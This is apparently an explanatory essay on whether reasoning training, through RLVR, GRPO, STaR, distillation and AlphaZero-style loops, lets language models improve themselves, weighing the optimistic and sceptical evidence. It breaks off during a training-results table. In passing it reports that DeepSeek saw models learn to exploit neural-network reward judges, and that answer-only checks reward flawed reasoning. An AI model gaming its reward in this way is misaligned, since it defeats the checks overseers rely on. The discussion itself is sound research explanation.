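# Does chain-of-thought reasoning let trained models improve themselves?

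## Reasoning models and the meanings of self-improvement

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through training to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successful models of this kind, and the rest of the industry soon followed. Much of the training uses text that the model itself wrote. The model produces many solutions to a problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

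Researchers disagree about whether this is self-improvement. Some think it is the start of a loop in which better reasoning produces better training material, which in turn improves reasoning. Others think the process only makes the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. On a middle view, training can build new abilities, but only from ones the model already has.

### How a language model writes

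A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

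P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Because the model picks tokens randomly, it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Because the probabilities multiply, a long solution can be very rare even when none of its parts is rare. For example, if a solution takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole solution right 59% of the time. If it gets each step right only 10% of the time, it gets the whole solution right once in 100,000 tries.

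The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training changes. Answering a question uses the weights but does not change them. Everything specific to the question is in the context, the text the model takes as input, including what it has written so far.

A model that writes out a chain of thought can spread the work over many tokens and use each intermediate result in the next step, while a model that answers at once has to get from question to answer in the computation behind the first few tokens. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add all the prime numbers below 20. The response lists the eight primes and adds them one at a time, getting 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and finally 77. No step is harder than adding two small numbers, because the running total is already written down. Some of this benefit comes without extra training. Guo, Yang and colleagues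 (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question substantially improves performance on complex tasks.

But the context is temporary. A model that works out a method in one conversation starts the next with the same weights, and the method is lost unless someone saves the text and either shows it to the model again or trains the model on it.

### Four ways to change the weights

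Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. For each token in a passage, a program computes a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token, based on the text before it. A token given probability 0.5 adds a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss and moves on to the next passage. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In research on reasoning, a base model is the model before the reasoning training under study, usually one that has only learned to predict text.

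Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, needs problems whose answers a machine can check. Whatever does the checking is the verifier. For the prime-number problem it can be a few lines of code that pull the final number out of the response and compare it with 77; for a programming task it can be a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs with known outputs. A round of RLVR then goes like this:

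1. The model samples several solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the rewarded solutions become more likely.
4. The adjusted model samples again.

Lambert notes that RLVR may train on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while ordinary fine-tuning goes through its examples once or twice. RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so a solution that contains a mistake but reaches the right answer earns the full reward.

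Guo and colleagues applied RLVR to DeepSeek-V3-Base without first training it to imitate worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled solutions per question. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

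Rejection fine-tuning is simpler. The model samples several solutions to each problem, a filter discards those with wrong final answers, and the model trains on the rest by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. Early self-training loops for reasoning used this method. It only discards wrong solutions, whereas many RLVR algorithms also train the model to make them less likely.

In distillation, a model called the student trains on text from another model, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The teacher writes solutions, and the student learns to predict them token by token. In another version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher picked. Guo and colleagues distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models, which then outperformed the ordinary instruction-trained versions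 of those models. The students in these cases improve with outside help. But the teacher can also be the same model with more time to think or with a search procedure added, and distillation is then a way to move the results of thinking into the model's weights.

Developers mix these methods. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the finished R1 in more stages. It first trained the model on thousands of example solutions in a conversational style, then applied RLVR. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the resulting model then generated candidate solutions, a filter kept the best, and DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning, before a last stage of reinforcement learning. A gain in the final model therefore has several possible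 sources, which is one reason researchers studying the effect of RLVR alone tend to prefer runs like R1-Zero's.

### What a single GRPO update does

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR and was used to train R1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a replacement for an older method that trained a second large model to estimate the first model's expected reward. GRPO needs less computation because it drops the second model and instead compares each solution with the other solutions to the same problem.

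The comparison produces a number for each solution, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model samples eight solutions to a problem and two are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether or not the step it belongs to is sound. The full formula also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

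| Correct out of 8 | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top row matters most for the dispute over self-improvement. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, however close any of the solutions came. The same happens in the bottom row, where the model always solves the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction favouring the correct solutions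 and the average direction favouring the wrong ones. The multiplier is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and falls to zero when the solutions are all right or all wrong.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G samples is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, 66% of eight-sample groups are unanimous, nearly always because every sample is wrong. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the figure is above 99%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would yield no update. To reduce this waste, many developers filter their training problems in advance, for instance keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This makes training more efficient,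 but it also excludes the problems the model cannot yet solve.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a model on applying five operations in a row to a string of characters. When trained directly with reinforcement learning, the model never sampled a correct result and so never received a reward, even with twice the sampling budget. After a short round of supervised training on composed examples, some of them imperfect, the model improved steadily under the same kind of reinforcement learning.

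### Counting successes with pass@k

Researchers usually use pass@k to measure whether a model ever produces a right answer. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts is correct.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and look, but for any single problem the result is then just a yes or a no, and it can easily flip on a second attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the c that are correct, and compute for each problem

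pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized draws that contain only wrong solutions, so the formula gives, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it in its explanation of the metric, the share of draws that would contain at least one success.

With n = 10 samples, c = 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three samples and 56 ways to choose three wrong ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average.

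Chen and colleagues' results show how far apart the two ends of the scale can be. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, using the same weights. The higher figure assumes that something can pick out the working program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. Researchers disagree about whether success at a large k counts as ability in any useful sense, partly because a model can guess a short numerical answer by luck.

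### Three things called self-improvement

Some of the disagreement comes from using "self-improvement" to mean different things. In the weakest sense, a model improves its answer within a single run. It writes a longer chain of thought, notices a mistake and corrects it, or it produces several solutions and chooses the most common answer. Voting this way raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9%, for a single answer, to 86.7%. Lambert notes that best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring model picks the best of N responses, also leaves the underlying model unchanged. All of these methods can be very useful to whoever asked the question, but the model answers the next question with the same weights.

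It is a stronger claim that a model can make lasting gains by training on its own reasoning, and R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is an example of such a gain. The new weights persist, so the model keeps the improvement in every later conversation. But R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily longer during training, and when Guo and colleagues doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both response length and accuracy jumped. Part of what the model learned was therefore to use more tokens per problem, which is the within-run kind of improvement, and some of the gain would presumably disappear if the model had to answer briefly.

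Most people who worry about self-improvement, or hope for it, picture a series of gains in which each makes the next possible. The definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that each round depend on and amplify the results of earlier ones, and that the process run without continuous human supervision. It allows verifiers and even teacher models, as long as the loop runs automatically once somebody has set it up. By this definition, RLVR with a human-written answer key can qualify. A stricter definition would accept only closed-loop self-training, in which the model judges its own outputs without an outside verifier.

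RLVR has a modest form of feedback from round to round, since each batch of solutions comes from the latest version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of this on a small model with 1.3 billion weights, comparing rejection fine-tuning on solutions from the original model with rejection fine-tuning on fresh solutions from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh solutions was clearly ahead later. This is evidence that a model's later outputs are better training material for it than its earlier ones, but it falls far short of showing an open-ended loop of improvement. As a model gets better at a fixed set of problems, more of its groups become all-correct, which leaves GRPO with less and less training signal. For improvement to compound, the model needs a supply of new problems at the limit of its ability, and training on them has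 to extend that limit.

### Search and acquisition

The rest of the dispute depends on whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve, which requires distinguishing search from acquisition. Search means using more samples or longer reasoning to find a solution that the model already produces with usable probability. Acquisition means a lasting change in the weights that lets the model solve problems that were previously out of practical reach.

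This distinction is different from the one between temporary and lasting gains. Training can make what search finds the model's default, which produces a lasting gain without acquisition. This is usually called sharpening, which means moving probability toward answers that the model already favours or can already recognise as good. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school-level word problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, when it always chose the most probable next token. The experiment then sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the base model. A single sample was correct 23.5% of the time, and within 64 samples the base model had solved all 29 problems, so none was out of reach before training, even though a user of the trained model would see 29 new abilities. The same paper finds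 that longer training can also add modest improvements in reasoning, so the example describes the effect of a short run on one small model and does not set a general limit.

A clear case of acquisition is harder to establish, because nobody can show that a model would never have produced a solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Even a model that solves a problem 4.5% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 64 times in a row. The definition of acquisition therefore refers to practical reach, and any claim of acquisition should include the number of samples taken. A solution that appears once in five tries and one that appears once in 100,000 are both, strictly, already in the model, but only the first is likely to turn up in a GRPO group of eight.

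Qu argues that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities until we specify what the base model can already do. He proposes measuring both how often the model produces complete correct solutions and whether it can perform the operations a solution needs, the primitive skills, separately. A model may add, copy and compare without fault but almost never combine the three into a solution. If training fixes that, the result seems to be more than mere search but less than a wholly new ability. Much of the middle position in the dispute concerns such cases.

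The difference matters a lot for forecasts. If RLVR only sharpens, a model's accuracy on one try should climb toward what its base model could manage in many tries, then level off. Further progress would require new outside input, such as more or better pretraining text, a stronger teacher, or solutions written by people. Spending more computing power on the same loop would improve reliability and little else. If training instead brings new problems within reach, each round can turn some all-wrong groups into mixed ones, which supply new updates, and progress can continue as long as there are suitable problems and a verifier to mark them. Guo and colleagues lean toward the optimistic forecast. They expect machines trained this way to surpass people on any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, and they leave tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to construct, as an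 open problem.

It is also unclear what counts as outside input. R1-Zero was trained without human-written solutions, but its base model had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues credit that pretraining with its ability to generate plausible candidate solutions. They add that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not include these answers deliberately, but the base model may have learned from them.

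## The case that reasoning drives self-improvement

People who expect reasoning to drive self-improvement point out that a model usually answers better when it thinks longer, so its slow answers can be used to train it to answer quickly. After that training, its quick answers are nearly as good as its slow ones used to be. When the model thinks for a long time again, it starts from better first guesses and should reach answers it could not reach before. Those answers become the next round of training examples.

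Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of problems right when it answers immediately and 60% when it reasons at length first. If training carries over three quarters of the difference, the immediate score rises to 55%. If long reasoning then raises the score to 70%, another round of training at the same rate adds about 11 points. If long reasoning still only reaches 60%, the next round adds less than four points and improvement soon stalls. The argument therefore holds only if reasoning keeps helping as the model improves and training preserves a good part of that benefit.

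### Iterated amplification and AlphaZero

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made this argument in an October 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. Christiano proposed a similar approach for other tasks, in which developers call a weak model many times to get a more considered judgement, then train the model to give that judgement directly. The repeated calls could let the model "think longer" about an issue. As the model, which he labels A, gets better, "the amplified policy becomes more powerful, and A chases this moving target." His interest was in safety, and he hoped that a model with roughly the right aims would keep them while it thought for longer, so developers would not have to write a reward function that captures everything people care about.

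*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the replies. The model then trains to predict the combined answer directly. At first the model's replies are useless, so it can only learn answers that the expert gives unaided. Once it has learned those, the expert can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns those answers too.

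In one of their five test tasks, the model is given a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and has to work out where an item ends up after k applications of the rule. To find the result of four applications, the expert asks the model for the result of two, then asks for two more from there. Once the model has learned to do four at once, the expert can get the result of eight in the same way. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for the other model.

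These tasks were easy to break down, though. The "expert" was a short hand-written program that always broke the questions down correctly, and a lookup supplied the basic facts without error. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real problems.

In the same year as Christiano's post, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) described a similar loop, called expert iteration, for the board game Hex. A slow search through possible moves trains a fast neural network, which then guides the search toward better moves. The most famous system of this kind is AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

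AlphaZero's network looks at a board position and produces two things: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

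loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search settled on 60%, the network learns to give it more. The next search then takes the move seriously from the start and can spend its effort looking further ahead.

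The program started with random network weights and no information about chess except the rules. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs, and it lost none of the games in a 100-game match against it. The program examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it used its network to choose which positions to examine. Nearly all the hardware was used to generate experience, with 5,000 processors playing the games and 64 newer ones training the network.

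### STaR, the first loop for language models

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, adapted expert iteration to chains of thought, which they call rationales. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only a handful of worked solutions. It goes like this:

1. The model reads about ten worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
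2. A program keeps the rationale if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in the right answer, and removes the hint, so that the example looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. The original model is fine-tuned on everything the program kept.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to the first step.

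Each round starts again from the original weights, so only the growing collection of rationales carries progress forward.

The model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, a problem that also affects GRPO. The hint helps because working backwards from an answer is easier than finding it. One example in the prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The rationale then only has to explain that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout.

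Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations from CommonsenseQA and school-level math word problems from GSM8K.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
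| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that had trained on the answers alone. The GSM8K score was still very low, and hints hardly helped there because they added only 0.5% of the training problems.

The best evidence of a loop came from adding long numbers. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter, so success in one round made the next possible. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Its overall accuracy on sums of up to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without rationales. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums,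 which it had never trained on.

STaR also had limits. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic, because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from. STaR keeps any rationale that comes with a right answer, but a right answer is weak evidence of good reasoning when a question has only five options, since a random guess succeeds one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied solutions in place of hints, but this let in more bad reasoning and made the models worse.

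Researchers still use the basic method, which *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) summarises as sampling plus verification. The paper proposes using it to teach models reasoning strategies as well as individual solutions. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main baseline for repeated self-training, but warns that such training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

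### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero made the optimistic view much more popular because it improved so much with so little instruction. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of their work, that their reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the required layout. They did not use a neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training. They also left out human-written solutions because they guessed that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

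As the model's AIME accuracy climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%, passing the average human competitor, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In the example Guo and colleagues print, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, rearranges, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts over.

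Guo and colleagues regard this behaviour as emergent, since they rewarded right answers and never reflection itself. That reward could still encourage reflection, because when a model catches a mistake halfway through a solution and so reaches the right answer, GRPO makes every token in the solution more likely, including the "wait". This explains why reflection would spread once it appears, but not where it comes from. Other researchers have since found similar reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning.

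R1-Zero also differs from the loop that Christiano described. AlphaZero's network learned to give the moves that a search would have found, without searching. R1-Zero learned to reason for longer and more effectively, so its training improved the answers it reached through long reasoning but was not designed to help it reach them faster.

DeepSeek came closer to the full loop when it used R1-Zero to help make R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of thousands of problems, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had another model rewrite them in a more natural style, with people checking the results. Training on these examples produced a model that scored only 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning brought the score back to 74.0%, and the finished R1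 reached 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's score. The gain on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was larger, from a rating of 1,444 for R1-Zero to 2,029 for R1. DeepSeek mainly wanted the rewritten examples to make the reasoning readable, so the small gain in mathematics isn't strong evidence against the loop, though it also gives little support for compounding gains.

### Why the loop might continue

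In a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that OpenAI's reasoning models generate training data for their successors: "Every problem that an o1 solves is now a training data point". The next model, o3, could learn from a cleaned-up version of the solution, without the dead ends. Gwern reasoned that longer search soon brings diminishing returns for any fixed model, so a developer does better to train on what the search found and then search again with the improved model. On this account, the main value of an expensive reasoning model may be the training data it produces. Gwern allowed that the method might give benchmark scores only a single large boost unless the gains spread far beyond the training tasks.

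In a September 2024 post, *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, Vladimir Nesov predicted that at some point "human data might become mostly unnecessary in post-training", the training that follows pretraining. His reason was that collecting human labels is slow and hard to scale, while models can generate training data automatically. Guo and colleagues similarly list the requirements as hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

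This optimism rests on the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries can still produce good training data if a program can quickly pick out the success. Programs can test code in seconds, and a proof checker can check each step of a formal proof without a reference proof to compare it with.

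An answer key is a different sort of verifier, because somebody has to solve the problem first. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used 26,000 mathematics questions with reference answers and left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Its tests for code also sometimes depended on earlier human work. For some contest problems, a DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests, and the team used people's correct submissions to discard faulty tests and their incorrect submissions to find tests that exposed errors. The training material still comes largely from problems people have already solved, though a model trained this way may well go on to solve new ones.

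Wider research is consistent with the idea that the verifier matters most. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it cannot. The strongest improvements came with the strongest verifiers. However, nearly all the papers studied improvement against a fixed outside standard, so they are good evidence that self-improvement loops work within limits, but much weaker evidence that a loop can go on indefinitely.

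### How far the AlphaZero analogy holds

AlphaZero is the best example of a self-improvement loop that went from random play to superhuman ability, so much of the optimistic case depends on how closely language models resemble it.

| What AlphaZero had | Whether language models have it |
|---|---|
| Exact rules | In formal proofs and running code, but not in ordinary prose |
| A final score for every game | Only where a verifier exists |
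| An opponent of matching strength | Not when training on a fixed set of problems |
| A search that improves on the first guess | Partly, through longer reasoning and repeated sampling |
| A start from random play | No, they start from human text |

AlphaZero simulates games using exact rules, so every position it reaches could occur in a real game. A chain of thought in English has no such guarantee. The model can write a false step and build on it for pages, and a verifier that checks only the final answer may miss the error. Formal proof is much closer to Go, since the checker rejects any step that breaks the rules.

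In the discussion under Christiano's post, a commenter pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. The final score therefore gives even a complete beginner useful information from its first game. A language model with random weights, by contrast, would almost never answer a mathematics question correctly, and would learn nothing from its failures. GPT-2 had a milder form of this problem with STaR.

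AlphaZero's opponent is harder to replace. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does, and neither side wins every game. In GRPO terms, most groups continue to contain both wins and losses. A fixed set of math problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, so someone has to supply new problems or the model has to invent them, which raises the question of who checks the answers.

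DeepSeek tried to borrow AlphaZero's search. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of the project's history, the team tried Monte Carlo tree search over tokens early on but dropped it, partly because the model meant to judge unfinished solutions was too hard to train. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a likely reason when discussing a different training method. A long chain of thought often revises or contradicts its earlier steps, so an unfinished solution is a poor guide to the final result. A Go position, by contrast, contains nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game. Longer reasoning and repeated sampling still help language models improve on their first guesses, but without AlphaZero's move-by-move guidance.

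Even a perfect analogy with game-playing systems would not establish general self-improvement. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so its gains on one task are more likely to spread to others. But Guo and colleagues found that R1-Zero, after training on problems with checkable answers, remained limited at writing and at answering open-ended questions.

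The different starting points matter most when judging what training achieved. AlphaZero's random weights held no knowledge of chess, so everything the network knew about good play must have come from the training loop. But R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems, so its gains could reflect either new ability or better use of what it learned in pretraining.

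## The case that reasoning only searches existing ability

Before any reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's base model got 15.6% of AIME answers right on a single try. Researchers who doubt that training adds new ability ask how many it would get right with hundreds of tries. If a base model can solve every problem that its trained version solves, given enough tries, then training has made it more reliable but has not enabled it to solve any new problems.

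The main evidence for the sceptical view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their base models. The trained models were clearly better with one try per problem, but the base models matched and then outperformed them when given dozens or hundreds of tries.

### Where the curves cross

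For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used four base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Another group had already trained each model with GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six test sets ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompts, with no worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens per solution. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the output less random than a temperature of 1 by making likely tokens even more likely. They drew 128 samples per problem on most test sets and 1,024 on AIME, then calculated pass@k for every k up to the number of samples.

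On all six test sets, the trained model led at k = 1 and the base model led at large k. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Two other trained models known for high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points above their base models, but the base models overtook them as k increased.

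A base model can do much worse than its trained version on one try and still solve more problems over many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but in 128 tries it will almost certainly solve all ten. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 is now 72%, but pass@128 has dropped to 80%. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the Minerva problems by how often the 7-billion-weight model solved them. After training, many more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but there were also more problems that the model never solved.

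The curves also crossed on geometry problems with pictures and on programming problems, where a model can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the test on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Training again raised accuracy without raising pass@k at large k, even on the problems used for training.

### Are the extra successes real?

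AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand tries may guess some of them correctly. To find out how often this happened, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23.

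The AIME check was much smaller. Yue and colleagues excluded 12 of the 30 problems because the base model sometimes guessed the answer without any reasoning. Of the remaining 18, the base model solved seven hard ones. Its reasoning was sound for five, and the researchers could not decide about a sixth. The trained model solved six, with sound reasoning for four.

Even these judgements depend on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution to an AIME problem about 900 residents who own various objects. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct. A strict marker would take off points for the arithmetic, but the method is sound and the answer is clearly not a random guess.

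The base and trained models also tended to solve the same problems. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a run of 51 programming problems, a trained model and its starting model both solved the same 19. The trained model also solved one other problem, and the starting model solved four others.

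A third test measured how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model. Perplexity is the usual measure:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token | text before it))

T is the number of tokens in the solution. If the base model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it predicts every token with certainty, the perplexity is 1. For each of two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues collected 16 solutions from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about the same as on its own more predictable solutions, and they conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

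This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens, which can hide a few decisive ones. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.05. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.08, but the chance of the base model picking all five is one in ten billion. So a solution can have low perplexity even when the base model has almost no chance of picking the few tokens it depends on.

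Rare solutions also make the boundary hard to draw in the pass@k tests. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained with reinforcement learning, reported that it solved four AIME problems that its starting model had failed in 64 tries. Yue and colleagues reply on their project website that the starting model solved all four when they kept sampling, three within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120. If the starting model solves the fourth problem about once in 5,000 tries, only about one in 640 GRPO groups of eight would contain a correct solution, so the problem was out of reach before training for most practical purposes.

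Yue and colleagues agree that it matters how likely the base model is to produce a solution. They suggest that reinforcement learning with millions of samples might find a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries, but almost certainly not one it produces once in ten billion.

### Six algorithms and one long run

The trained models in these comparisons came from different groups using different methods, so Yue and colleagues also did their own training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH dataset with each of six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified. To score each algorithm, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. If training only makes search more efficient, this gap measures the efficiency still to be gained. On 821 problems kept out of training, the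 gap was between 41 and 45 points for all six.

They ran GRPO for longer than the others and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
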